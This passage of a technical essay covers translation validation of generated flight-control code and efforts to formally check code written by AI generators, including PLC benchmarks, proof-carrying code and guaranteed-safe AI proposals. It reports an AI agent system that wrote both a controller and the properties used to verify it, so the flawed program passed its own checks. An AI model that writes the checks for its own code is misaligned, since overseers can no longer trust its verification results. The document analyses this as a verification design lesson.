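Next, the checker matches m with s and out_m with out_c. The input u is the same on both sides. The checker compares the variables only once in each pass, after the code has finished its computation, because partway through a pass the code's memory doesn't correspond to any state of the model.

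The checker then generates two conditions, which together make a proof by induction. The base condition requires the two programs to start in matching states, which they do if m and s are both zero. The step condition covers every later cycle:

u is the same, m = s, and both sets of equations hold ⟹ out_m = out_c and m′ = s′

If both conditions hold, the outputs agree in the first cycle, and the stored values agree at the end of it. The second cycle therefore also starts from matching states, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

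Finally, the checker passes each condition to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula false. If none exist, the condition holds for every command and stored value.

The solver finds a counterexample for the faulty code. Since m equals s, y equals y1, so the outputs lim(y) and lim(y1) are the same. But the model stores y while the code stores lim(y1), and these differ when y exceeds 15. For example, if m and s are both 15 and the command is 20, y is 15.5. The model stores 15.5 and the code stores 15, although both send 15 to the surface. If the pilot then releases the stick, the model's next output is 13.95 degrees and the code's is 13.5.

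This code would have passed a test that compared outputs throughout the 20-degree step. The solver needed only one cycle to find the fault because the step condition also compares the programs' stored state.

Pnueli and colleagues also planned for errors in the checker itself. When it accepts a translation, it writes out a proof, which a second, rudimentary program checks. They wanted this second program to be simple enough that people could almost verify it by reading it.

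The term "translation validation" sometimes also refers to a weaker method. OPENCPS's *Translation validation and traceability concept from acausal hybrid models to generated code*, a report from a European research project, proposes running the same tests on the model and the code, then tracing the structure of one to the other. This needs no solver, but it compares values only for the tested inputs.

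### False alarms

Correct code can still fail a condition. Suppose the surrounding software already keeps the pilot's command between −15 and 15. The filter moves a tenth of the way from its stored value towards the command, so the stored value also stays in that range. The extra limit in the code never acts, and the two programs behave identically.

The solver still reports a failure because the step condition starts from any pair of matching states, including ones the program can never reach. If m and s are 16 and the command is 15, the model stores 15.9 and the code stores 15. To rule out this false alarm, the checker needs an invariant, a statement that holds in every reachable state. Here the invariant is that s lies between −15 and 15. The checker must prove that s starts in this range and that each cycle keeps it there. It can then ignore the case where s is 16.

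Industrial generators cause the same problem when the code they produce skips repeated work. Ryabtsev (2009), in *Translation validation*, a thesis at the Technion in Israel, describes a part of a model that outputs a default value while it is switched off. The model sets the default in every cycle. The generated code sets it only in the cycle in which the part switches off, and then keeps it in memory. The solver can therefore consider an impossible state in which the part is off and the output has some other value. Ryabtsev's tool automatically adds the invariant that the output equals its default whenever the part is off.

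Arithmetic is another source of false alarms. Exact reasoning about floating-point multiplication is too slow for large programs, so these tools usually replace each operation with an uninterpreted function. The solver can then use only the fact that the same operation on the same inputs gives the same result. This is enough to show that y equals y1, because the model and the code apply the same operations in the same order.

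If the generator had written `0.1f * (u - y) + y`, the solver would raise a false alarm, because it no longer has the rule that swapping the two terms of an addition leaves the result unchanged. The developers can add that rule. If the generator had written `0.9f*y + 0.1f*u`, the alarm would be justified, because this version can round differently. The cruder method is safer in this case, since a solver that treated the numbers as exact real numbers would wrongly accept the code.

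### A turbine program and a fuel controller

In practice, the frequency of such alarms matters more than whether the method works on a small filter. Pnueli, Shtrichman and Siegel (1998), in *The Code Validation Tool (CVT)*, tested their checker on a turbine program from the French engine maker SNECMA. The specification was a few thousand lines long and had more than 1,000 variables. The commercial code generator applied more than 100 optimization rules, some of which removed internal variables of the model.

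The tool splits the step condition into small parts and keeps only the equations each part depends on. It first leaves almost all operations uninterpreted. If a proof fails, it tries again with the meaning of comparisons restored, since the generator may have turned a < b into b > a. It also reduces the number of cases. With 150 variables, the simple method allows 150 values for each, giving 150^150 combinations, while the tool often needs fewer than 100.

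| Part of the turbine program | Conditions | Proved | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 530 | All | 1:54 |
| M2 | 533 | All | 1:30 |
| M3 | 124 | All | 0:27 |
| M4 | 308 | All | 2:22 |
| M5 | 860 | All but 3 | 3:31, plus the unfinished ones |

The three exceptions were conditions that depended on most of the program and contained too many arithmetic operations to check in reasonable time. The result was good for 1998, but a team seeking certification would have to review the code behind those three conditions by hand.

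Ngo, Talpin and colleagues, in *Modular Translation Validation of a Full-sized Synchronous Compiler using Off-the-shelf Verification Tools*, later applied the approach to a 20-year-old code generation suite with 500,000 lines of C, using an existing solver, Yices. Proving a generator of that size correct would be a very large project.

Simulink is harder to check than languages such as SIGNAL because it has no official formal semantics. In *Translation Validation*, Ryabtsev and Strichman (2009) presented tvs, a checker for Real-Time Workshop, which was then MathWorks' code generator for Simulink. They had to take the meaning of each block from the manuals. If they misread a manual, tvs might reject correct code or accept code that differs from what the engineer simulated. But Ryabtsev points out that a company without a generator's source code can't prove the generator correct and can only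 check its output.

Their largest example was a fuel injection controller with about 100 blocks and 250 lines of generated code for each step. Yices proved the condition in about a second. When they changed the condition to make it false, the solver typically found a counterexample within ten seconds.

The team first had to make six kinds of changes by hand, which Ryabtsev lists in an appendix. They separated out the state machines, which tvs did not support, replaced one unsupported block with an addition, and removed another, so they proved the translation of a simplified controller. They also matched some inputs manually, because tvs finds matching variables by name and the generator had renamed those inputs.

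Another change was needed because tvs read constants from the model with 15 digits, while the generated code wrote them with 17. In double precision, the filter's gain would appear as 0.1 in one and 0.10000000000000001 in the other. A C compiler turns both into the same stored number, but the solver treats them as different. Each new generator brings its own problems of this kind, though they are easy to fix once found.

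In the General Motors paper *Translation validation for stateflow to C* (2014), Sampath, Rajeev and Ramesh applied translation validation to Simulink's state machines because testing can't guarantee that the translation introduced no bugs.

### Validators with a proof of their own

A checker may also accept code that it should reject. Tristan and Leroy observed in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators* (2008) that this is difficult to test for, because correct translations are plentiful but a thorough collection of incorrect ones is hard to put together. They proved the checker correct instead.

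Let V be a checker that compares a source program S with compiled code C. Tristan and Leroy proved a theorem of this form:

V(S, C) = true  ⟹  C behaves as S prescribes

A new compiler can run the old one, apply V to the result, and stop with an error unless V accepts. Every program it delivers has passed V, so it has the same kind of guarantee as a compiler that has been proved correct. The old compiler can use guesswork and any programming technique, and can even contain bugs, because the new compiler reports an error when the old one's output is wrong.

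They tried this on instruction scheduling, an optimization that reorders instructions so that the processor can run several at once. Their validator executes both versions symbolically, writing each final value as a formula over the starting values. For the filter, take this sequence:

```
t1 = u - y
t2 = 0.1 * t1
y  = y + t2
```

The final y is y₀ + 0.1 × (u₀ − y₀), where y₀ and u₀ are the starting values of y and u. A scheduler may move an unrelated instruction between these lines without changing the formula. If it moved the last line above the second, y would become y₀ plus whatever t2 held before, and the validator would reject the code.

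Besides comparing formulas, the validator records every operation that could fail, and rejects code that performs one the original didn't. Comparing formulas alone would miss a program that computes x/0, discards the result and sets x to 1. It ends with the same formula as a program that only sets x to 1, but it may crash.

The two validators took one person-year and about 11,000 lines of Coq. One validator caught errors that the researchers inserted on purpose and also an unintended bug in their first version of a scheduler. Checking usually took about as long as scheduling, but it took ten times longer on an encryption program because the validator repeatedly compared the same subformulas. The 2008 theorem covered only executions that end, so it did not yet apply to a controller's endless main loop.

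A checker that has been proved correct applies the same principle to CompCert's register allocator. Suppose the allocator puts t1 in register 2, which already holds y. The last addition would then use t1 in place of y. The checker works backwards through the code and keeps a list of which variable each register must hold. Before the addition, register 2 must hold y, but the subtraction has overwritten it with t1, so CompCert reports an error and generates no code.

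A validator can also keep working when the optimizer changes. In *Code Transformations to Increase Prepass Scheduling Opportunities in CompCert*, Fasse (2021) added a step that renames registers to give the scheduler more freedom, and the existing validation approach needed no modification.

The validator's proof still depends on the formal descriptions of both languages. *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of slides from the Hasp Project, describes a checker that decompiles the machine code produced by an ordinary compiler, converts the result and the C code into graphs, and uses two solvers to check whether the graphs are equivalent. Nobody had verified the conversion into graphs, so it belongs to the trusted base along with the solvers.

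### The MathWorks arrangement and its qualification burden

MathWorks leaves Embedded Coder, its current generator for embedded software, unqualified. It sells aviation companies a separate tool, Simulink Code Inspector, that compares the generated code with the model.

The Inspector matches structure rather than proving equivalence with a solver. It looks for the operations and data in the code that correspond to each block, parameter and setting in the model, and checks the code for anything without a counterpart in the model. In the filter, it would look for a subtraction, a gain of 0.1, an addition, a delay and a limiter, with the addition feeding the delay. In the faulty code the limiter feeds the delay, so the structures don't match. The engineers can use only the blocks and settings that the Inspector supports.

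MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)* supplies plans, tool operational requirements, test cases and procedures for qualifying the company's verification tools. MathWorks states that the kit does not "prequalify" anything, so each project must still make its own case for qualification.

At Level A, a generator that nobody checks must be qualified to TQL-1, while a checker that only replaces source-code review needs TQL-5, because it can miss errors but can't introduce them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a generator makes a mistake in one build out of 1,000 and the checker misses one mistake in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, a wrong translation gets through in one build out of 100,000.

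In return, the team gives up the relief in low-level testing that a qualified generator would bring.

TQL-5 qualification also gives little evidence of how good a checker is. The tests show that the tool meets its stated requirements on the examples someone wrote, and examples of wrong code are harder to write than examples of correct code. Tristan and Leroy's theorem is much stronger evidence, but the standard doesn't require such a proof for a verification tool at any level.

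### What a check costs on every build

Most of a qualified generator's cost comes at the start, but a checker's alarms can return with every version of the software. In the turbine program, 3 of 2,355 conditions remained open. If we guess ten conditions per sheet, a program of 3,600 sheets, the size of Airbus's test program, would have 36,000. At the same rate, people would have to examine about 46 conditions after a complete build. If each took an hour, that would take more than a working week, and Airbus has only a few days for each build.

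Newer solvers would probably leave fewer conditions open, and a team could reuse its earlier analysis for parts that hadn't changed. The team can also avoid alarms by restricting the generator. Tristan and Leroy tailored their validators to reordering within short stretches of code, and they believe the validators raise no false alarms for these changes, though they haven't proved it. They considered optimizations that move work across loop boundaries the hardest to validate. A team that turns off the optimizations its checker can't validate gets slower code, as Airbus did when it turned off its compiler's optimizations.

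Checkers need maintenance too. Ryabtsev notes that changes in the generator affect translation validation less than they affect a compiler proof, but that a change in the modelling language or its file format can break translation validation. A new optimization in the generator can also break the checker's assumptions about which variables match. When that happens, a sound checker rejects correct code, which delays the project but doesn't endanger the aircraft.

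Translation validation is also limited to the properties in its definition of equivalence. The step condition compares values once per cycle, but it does not check execution time or stack use. If the generator added a loop that repeated a useless calculation a million times, the values would still match, but the controller would miss its deadline. Airbus computes its time bounds with a separate tool that analyses the executable, and a team that checks its generator's output would need something similar.

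### Proofs that travel with the code

In all of these methods, the receiver has to work out why the code is right. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gives that job to the producer. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as "the program reads only the memory it has been given". A small program on the receiver's side generates from the code the formula that must hold for the code to obey the policy. The producer sends a proof of that formula along with the code, and the receiver checks the proof before running anything.

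Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can be very difficult. Necula and Peter Lee had demonstrated the idea with packet filters, small programs that users load into an operating system to select network traffic. The system doesn't have to trust the user or the user's compiler. If someone alters the code on the way, either the proof fails the check or the altered code still obeys the safety policy.

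In 1998 Pnueli and colleagues preferred their own method because it was fully automatic, whereas they said a crucial part of the work in proof-carrying code was manual. For a code generator, much of this work can be automated, because the generator contains information about what each piece of its output is for.

Ewen Denney and Bernd Fischer used this approach at NASA's Ames Research Center, where researchers had built generators for statistical software and for filters that estimate a spacecraft's position and attitude. In *Certifiable Program Generation* (2005) and related papers, they extended such generators to write annotations along with the code. An annotation is a statement about the program at a certain point. Loop invariants are the hardest annotations for a proof tool to find.

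For example, a loop might set the six elements of an array to zero before the controller reads them. To prove that no element is read before it has a value, a proof tool needs a statement that, at the start of pass i, all elements before element i have been set. The generator adds this statement as an annotation when it writes the loop. Another program combines the annotations with the safety policy into formulas, and an automatic theorem prover tries to prove them.

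Nobody has to trust the annotations, because a bad one can cause a false alarm but can't get unsafe code accepted. This holds as long as the prover and the program that builds the formulas are correct. If the generator wrongly claimed that element i had also been set, the claim would be false at the start of the loop, and the proof would fail. If an annotation were true but too weak, the proof that the later read is safe would fail.

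Denney and Fischer later inferred the annotations from the code. Generators use a small number of fixed patterns for tasks such as initialising an array, so a tool can recognise the pattern and add the matching annotation. The method therefore also works with a generator that the team can't modify. A language model may write code without recurring patterns, and such a tool would recognise less of it.

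The policies covered array bounds, initialization before use, and some properties specific to the field, such as the symmetry of the matrix describing an estimate's uncertainty. Code that satisfies all of these policies can still estimate the wrong position.

### Equivalence checking and property checking

The NASA tools check properties of the code, so they need only a specification, for example "the output never exceeds 15 degrees in either direction". Translation validation checks that the code is equivalent to a source model, which must therefore be available. Four versions of the filter's code show how much the two kinds of check differ.

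| Version of the code | Equivalent to the model | Output within 15 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Limits only the output | Yes | Yes |
| Also limits the stored value | No | Yes |
| Always outputs zero | No | Yes |
| Has no limiter | No | No |

A controller that never moves the surface satisfies the property. Further properties would exclude it, such as a requirement that the output come within half a degree of 10 within 30 cycles of a step to 10 degrees. The filter meets this requirement, with a gap of 0.42 degrees after 30 cycles. But so does the version that limits the stored value, because it behaves the same until the filtered angle passes 15 degrees. To exclude that version too, someone has to notice that the way the surface returns after a long command above 15 degrees matters, and then write a property for it. As the properties become more detailed, they come closer to being a design model.

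The equivalence checker relies on the engineers having made these decisions when they drew the model. If they had put the limiter in the wrong place, the checker would accept code with the same mistake and reject code that corrected it. A property checker could catch the mistake if the property came from the high-level requirements rather than from the model.

How a team can check the output depends on what the AI generator receives. If engineers give it a finished design model and ask for C code, the team can compare the code with the model. If they give it a sentence in English and it writes the C directly, the team has no model to compare the code with and can check only the properties that someone has written down.

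## The case for checking everything an AI generator writes

Translation validation requires no knowledge of the generator, and several AI-safety researchers want to trust AI systems in the same way. They argue that engineers do not need to understand the AI that wrote a controller if they can rely on the specification and the checker.

The argument depends on checking being much easier than writing. An AI system may need millions of attempts, and a method nobody can follow, to find a good controller, but a checker only has to examine the result. Suppose an AI generator supplies a function g in place of the filter, perhaps a neural network with a million weights, and the engineers put their own limiter after it:

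```c
x = g(u);                  /* written by the AI */
if (x > 15.0f)        out = 15.0f;
else if (x >= -15.0f) out = x;
else                  out = -15.0f;
```

Engineers can prove that the surface command stays within 15 degrees without understanding g. One of the three branches always sets the output, and each gives a value in the range. Even NaN, which passed through the earlier limiter, fails both comparisons here and ends in the last branch. The engineers still have to show that g returns in time and writes only to its own memory, but neither check requires knowing what g computes. Full deflection is a poor response to a numerical error, but a specification that includes only the limit would allow it.

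### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) generalize this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to it. The specification is the property the system should have. The verifier produces a proof, or some weaker quantitative assurance, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

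For the code above, the world model could describe the actuator. Let s be the angle of the surface, and suppose that in each cycle it moves a fraction a of the way to the command:

s[k+1] = s[k] + a (out[k] − s[k])

The specification requires the surface to stay within 16 degrees in either direction. The engineers don't know the exact value of a, but they are sure it lies between 0 and 1. For any such a, the new angle is a weighted average of the old angle and the command. So if the surface starts at zero and every command is within 15 degrees, the angle stays within 15 degrees and the specification holds. This argument covers the whole range of a instead of one best guess, which is the kind of cautious overestimate that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for where feasible.

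The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the real actuator overshoots, a is greater than 1. With a = 1.2, a command of 15 degrees moves the surface from 0 to 18 degrees in one cycle. The proof would still be valid for the model, but it would not apply to the real aircraft.

Translation validation compares the code only with the design model, whereas a guaranteed-safe system also needs a formal description of the aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world. They say the right level of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system.

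Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had gone further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), arguing that proof is the only route to powerful AI that people can control, and that AI will make proofs practical because it can search for them. An AI system would deliver its program with a proof, as in Necula's proof-carrying code, and people would verify the proof with a simple checker.

Both groups have since started building the missing tools. Dalrymple set up the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, and Tegmark helped measure how well language models write programs that are proved correct. For the world model, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model as it acts, and build from it a symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers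 could measure the error of such a symbolic version. The proposal is still a research agenda and has not produced an aircraft model.

### Factory controllers and the model checker

Most experiments with AI-written control code involve programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that run conveyor belts, water plants and power stations. Like a flight-control computer, a PLC runs its program in cycles, here called scans. Engineers often write the programs in a standard language called Structured Text.

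Success rates in these experiments show how often an AI system produces code that passes a check. When code fails the check, the team loses time but nobody is in danger. At a success rate of 82 percent, engineers building a controller from 100 parts would have to finish about 18 of them some other way. The danger comes from wrong programs that pass, and a success rate doesn't show how many of those there are.

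To measure that, researchers would need programs with known faults. According to *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification* (2026), PLC verification had no standard collection of such programs. The paper's suite has 50 benchmarks in 83 program variants, each with a formal property and an expected verdict. Each violation comes with an input that triggers it.

In 2024, Fakih and colleagues built LLM4PLC, an early generator in which a language model turned an English requirement into Structured Text. A grammar checker, a compiler and a model checker examined the code. Their error messages went back to the model, and a user guided the repairs. The survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the pass rate on a manufacturing testbed rose from 47 to 72 percent.

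A successor, Agents4PLC, replaced the user with separate AI agents for planning, coding and verification. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) reports that in the original Agents4PLC results with GPT-4o, 68 percent of 16 easy tasks and 42.3 percent of 7 medium ones passed verification.

Newer models have made both sets of figures out of date. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and a third system, AutoPLC, on seven recent models and compared them with their own system. They used 117 tasks from the Agents4PLC benchmark, each asking for one self-contained program. The tool PLCverif translated every program and its properties into input for the model checker nuXmv. The generating models were not given these properties.

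Before the comparison, PLC engineers reviewed the benchmark and found defects in the answer key for 43 tasks. Some properties had wrong constants, which can make a correct program fail. Others contradicted each other, and some were true of any program, so every program passed them. The team revised 53 tasks in all, which left 607 properties.

| System | Average of seven models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
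| LLM4PLC | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| SemaPLC without its tools and instructions | 55.3% | 71.8% |
| AutoPLC | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | 72.6% | 82.1% |

SemaPLC's lead over AutoPLC with GPT-5.5 is less than three points. Tu and colleagues did not measure how much the results vary between runs. The choice of model mattered about as much as the system around it. GPT-5.5 alone nearly matched SemaPLC's average.

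A program passes in this table if the model checker proves at least 80 percent of its properties. With about five properties per task, a passing program may have one that is violated or undecided. That property could be the interlock that keeps a motor from running while its guard is open, so a Level A project would have to require proof of every property.

The checker also failed to decide many properties. In a separate set of 1,293 SemaPLC programs, it reached a verdict on 75.7 percent of the properties of programs without timers or real numbers, 87 percent for programs that used real numbers, and none of the 174 properties of the 32 programs with timers. Flight-control software also needs timers, for example to disconnect a computer only after its two channels have disagreed for long enough. A team that accepts only proved code would have to write or verify those parts by other means.

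### Checking every scan

A model checker covers every possible input but checks only the properties that someone has written. Comparing a program with a known good one checks all of its outputs, though only for the inputs tried. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison in a benchmark of 301 tasks. It runs each generated program and a hidden reference program on the same inputs and compares all outputs after every scan. Across eight models and four ways of using them, 84 percent of the programs compiled and 72 percent matched the reference throughout.

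One of the failures came from GPT-4o. The task was a shift register, which moves four stored bits along by one place and inserts a new bit at the front. The generated program did this in the wrong order, in essence as follows:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

The first line overwrites Q0 with the new bit, and the next three copy that bit into every other place. With 1111 stored and a new bit of 0, the register should hold 0111, but the program produced 0000. Two scans later, a reset cleared both programs and they agreed again, so a test that checked only the last scan would have passed. The full comparison found 157 failures. Checking only the last scan missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan missed 34.

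A model checker would also have caught the mistake if someone had specified that each bit takes its neighbour's old value. The comparison proves nothing about inputs that weren't tested, and half of the tasks ran for 15 scans or fewer.

A recording of an old controller can also serve as the specification. In *Trace2ST*, Chang and Khan (2026) studied plants that have lost a controller's source code but still log its inputs and outputs. They gave the language model Claude a summary of 4,000 recorded scans and let it revise its program up to three times. Of 47 rebuilt programs, 43 reproduced the recording exactly. On new random inputs, the programs agreed with the originals on an average of 94 percent of scans.

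Agreement fell to 83 percent on inputs designed to reach rare behaviour, and for one pulse generator it fell from 100 to 13 percent. The recording had not covered the parts of the program that produce this behaviour. When Chang and Khan added one recording of rare behaviour for 31 programs, agreement on further inputs of that kind rose from 80 to 98 percent.

Chang and Khan also tested the rebuilt programs against 275 rules supplied with the benchmark. After the extra recording, the rebuilt programs satisfied 271. The originals satisfied 273, because two rules conflicted with the original code. In one case, the code let an operator lower a capacity below the number of items already counted. Chang and Khan checked the rules by replaying inputs, so a rule that held might still fail on an input they never tried.

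### A simulated plant as the world model

A program can satisfy a property about its signals while the machine does the wrong thing. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore connected generated programs to a simulated plant. After each scan, the simulator moves the grippers, conveyors and workpieces, then computes the sensor readings for the next scan from their new positions. The simulator is a world model in the sense of guaranteed-safe AI, but the researchers use it to run test cases and prove nothing about the cases they did not run.

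In one example, a program tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper closes slowly, even within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece. The program should have waited for the sensor that confirms the grip.

GPT-5.5 completed about 84 percent of cases at both the easy and medium levels. On hard tasks, where independent jobs share equipment, it completed 25 percent. Safety violations occurred in 65 percent of the hard cases that involved moving devices and 32 percent of those that involved handling workpieces. The reference programs completed all 473 cases without a violation, so the tasks were solvable.

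Kim and colleagues then adapted LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC to these tasks, all with GPT-5.5. None consistently improved results. On the hard motion tasks, GPT-5.5 alone succeeded in 23 percent of cases, while the adapted LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC succeeded in none. Kim and colleagues caution that these results apply to their adaptations and budgets, not to the original systems.

In one case, Agents4PLC wrote both a controller and the properties used to check it. Both required the receiving station to confirm that it had the workpiece before the gripper let go, but in the plant the station can confirm this only after the gripper lets go. The program passed its checks but could never finish the job. A checker with a model of the plant could have found the deadlock if the specification had required the workpiece to arrive. This failure supports Dalrymple and colleagues' decision to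 make the world model a separate part of the guarantee, and it counts against letting a generator write the properties used to check its own code.

The simulator doesn't model contact forces or bending parts, so a program that succeeds in it may still drop a real workpiece.

### C code with proved contracts

Avionics software is more often written in C, for which Airbus already uses contracts and proofs. Sevenhuijsen, Etemadi and Nyberg (2024), in *VeCoGen*, had a language model write C functions to such contracts. Two of them worked at the truck maker Scania. A contract for the filter's limiter might look like this in ACSL, the contract language that they used:

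```c
/*@ requires \valid(out) && \is_finite(y);
    assigns  *out;
    ensures  -15.0 <= *out <= 15.0;
    ensures  -15.0 <= y <= 15.0 ==> *out == y;
*/
void limit(float y, float *out);
```

Here `requires` introduces the assumptions and `ensures` the guarantees, while `assigns` lists the only memory that the function may change. (For a y of 20 degrees, this contract accepts any output in the range, even 0.)

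VeCoGen gives the model the contract, an English description and some tests, and prompts it for ten candidate functions. Frama-C, a verification tool for C, turns the contract and each candidate into logical formulas, and automatic provers try to prove them. Frama-C also adds formulas that rule out run-time errors such as integer overflow. If no candidate passes verification, VeCoGen picks one of those that passed the most tests and returns it to the model with the error messages, for up to ten rounds.

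Using its default model, GPT-3.5-turbo, VeCoGen solved 13 of 15 programming-competition problems. Each could be solved with a single short function without loops. The researchers left out loops because they usually need handwritten invariants. They also chose only problems that an expert could specify within three hours, so for functions this short, writing the contract may have taken longer than writing the code.

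A contract proved in this way holds for the C code no matter who wrote it. If a team compiled that code with CompCert, it would have the chain of proofs that the Airbus engineers proposed, with an AI system in place of the programmer. The proofs would not cover the first step, in which somebody has to turn the requirement into a contract.

*AutoFraming* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) uses a language model to write contracts for existing C functions, concentrating on the clauses about which memory a function may use. All of these clauses were free of errors for 92.9 percent of 84 functions from real systems. An older tool had written a contract for a function that adds two numbers and stores the sum. Frama-C proved the contract in full, but the contract did not forbid storing the sum in the same memory location as the second number. When called that way with 3 and 5, the function stored 6 instead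 of 8, because it overwrote the 5 before reading it.

A failed proof doesn't always mean that the code is wrong. *AutoICE* (2025), which describes another system for generating verifiable C, explains that the provers work within set limits and that a formula they can't settle in time goes back to the developer, who may have to change the code, the contract or the proof. In an automated loop, the model may therefore rewrite a correct function until the provers can verify it, which is safe but takes extra time.

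### Programs that arrive with their proofs

Tests in programming languages with built-in contracts and proofs now give a better picture of what language models can prove than VeCoGen's 15 problems do. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues gave ordinary language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs that provably satisfy them. The models succeeded on 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27 percent in Lean.

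Part of the difference comes from how much of the proof each tool finds automatically. In Dafny and Verus, the model adds hints such as loop invariants and a solver proves most of the rest, while in Lean the model has to write more of the proof. The problems also differed between the languages, so the three figures don't measure the same task.

Progress has been fast where the model only has to prove a finished program correct. On an established Dafny benchmark, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

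These results support Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that AI will make proofs easy to produce. They don't test the part of the argument about specifications, because the researchers supplied those. The programs were mostly short exercises with precise answers, such as sorting a list, and none of them controlled a moving object.

### Compiler optimizations proposed by a model

Output checking is better suited to optimizations than to new controllers, because the original code is already a complete specification. A checker only has to compare the optimized code with the original.

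Suppose a program multiplies a 32-bit unsigned integer x by 8 and then divides by 8. A language model might propose replacing both operations with x, which is wrong when x × 8 does not fit in 32 bits. For x = 536,870,912, the product is exactly 2³², which the processor stores as 0, so the original code returns 0 and the replacement returns 536,870,912. A solver finds such a value automatically. Given the counterexample, the model might next propose clearing the top three bits of x, which is correct for every input and saves an instruction. Checking either proposal does not require knowing how the model arrived at it.

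In *LLM-Vectorizer* (2024), Taneja and colleagues had a language model rewrite loops so that the processor could handle several array elements at once. They then used a checker called Alive2 to compare each new version with the original. Alive2 proved 38.2 percent of the rewritten programs correct, but those proofs cover only a limited number of passes through each loop.

In *LPO*, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimized short sequences of instructions without loops, where a checker can cover every case. Their system asks a model for a better sequence, checks it against the original and returns any counterexample to the model. Over eleven months it found 62 optimizations that the widely used LLVM compiler had missed. LLVM's developers confirmed 28 of them and had already fixed another 13.

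Here the model proposes optimizations and the checker accepts or rejects them, as the argument for output checking requires. The remaining risk is an error in the checker, Alive2, which has no machine-checked proof, unlike the validators that Tristan and Leroy wrote for CompCert. A team that wanted such optimizations in a Level A compiler would need evidence that the checker is correct or would have to test the object code as usual.

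### Generated code on real machines

Some AI-written controllers have run on real equipment, but with weaker checks than those in the verification experiments. LLM4PLC demonstrated its controllers on a physical testbed. At a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, Kersting and Benndorf used a language model to program a small machine that pushes chrome, red and black metal discs onto a conveyor belt and sorts them into boxes.

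An engineer asked for a particular sequence of discs, had the code compiled and approved its transfer to the controller, and the machine carried out the sequence. The code had compiled but had not been formally checked. The researchers first had to tell the model where the discs were stored and which way the belt ran, because the list of inputs and outputs didn't include this information. A formal world model would need the same facts.

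The robot maker KUKA uses SemaPLC in its engineering software. Tu and colleagues, some of whom work at KUKA, cite reports from several internal projects that PLC development takes 45 percent less time on average. One engineer finished a customer's programs in a day and planned to use them on site after a holiday. SemaPLC checks code by reviewing it against the requirement, compiling it and testing it on a running controller. The researchers used the model checker only to score the benchmark. Final acceptance still depends on plant tests that engineers control.

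*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes a two-week trial in which nine developers at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO used a coding assistant on active production projects. They used its checking function more than any other, including on code they had written themselves.

That function looks for patterns in a program's text, such as a pointer used without first being tested. It can't follow how data moves through the program, and Zinovyeva and colleagues say that production use still requires established checking tools. The function found fewer violations in generated C code than in the engineers' code, but the researchers attribute the difference to what the function rewards, not to better code.

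In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had a language model write an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They checked it with static analysis, unit tests and a driving simulator. None of these accounts describes a certified product with an AI-written controller proved by a formal tool.

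## Qualifying an AI generator, or placing it ahead of a qualified one

A team that checks everything an AI system writes must still deal with whatever the checker can't decide, such as the timer properties that PLCverif left open. Two other proposals rely less on checking generated code. A vendor could qualify the AI generator itself, as Ansys qualified KCG. Alternatively, AI could draft the design model, engineers could review it, and an already qualified generator could write the code.

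### A language model against DO-330

An AI generator would need TQL-1 if nobody verified the Level A code it wrote. The edition of DO-330 that EASA recognises dates from December 2011, long before language models could write useful code. In *AI-Based Tooling* (2026), Olivier Charrier of Wind River, a supplier of embedded operating systems, asked whether an AI tool could earn certification credit without human involvement. He objected that AI results are probabilistic, which fits badly with a process built on predictability. He also asked how the AI had been trained, how often it makes mistakes and whether anyone can explain its decisions. He would keep a human in the loop until the standard changes.

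Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. A language model consists of a fairly short program and billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. The program reads the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token (a fragment of text), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

Qualification under DO-330 starts with operational requirements, which state what the tool must do with each input. KCG has translation rules for this. For a language model that turns English into C, the obvious requirement is that the code should match the meaning of the text, but nobody can test this without deciding what each text means. A tester would have to choose where the 15-degree limit applies before calling any output wrong. A model with a narrower job and known rules, such as translating Scade into C, would avoid this difficulty, but KCG already does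 that job.

Defining the input language poses a similar problem. KCG stops with an error when it receives an illegal model, whereas a language model will produce something for almost any text. A team could put a small conventional program in front of the language model that accepts only sentences of a fixed form, such as "When A holds, the output shall reach B within N cycles". That would solve the problem but remove much of the reason for using AI, since a conventional generator can often translate sentences with one exact meaning. An AI generator would still be useful where a sentence specifies the result but not how to compute it.

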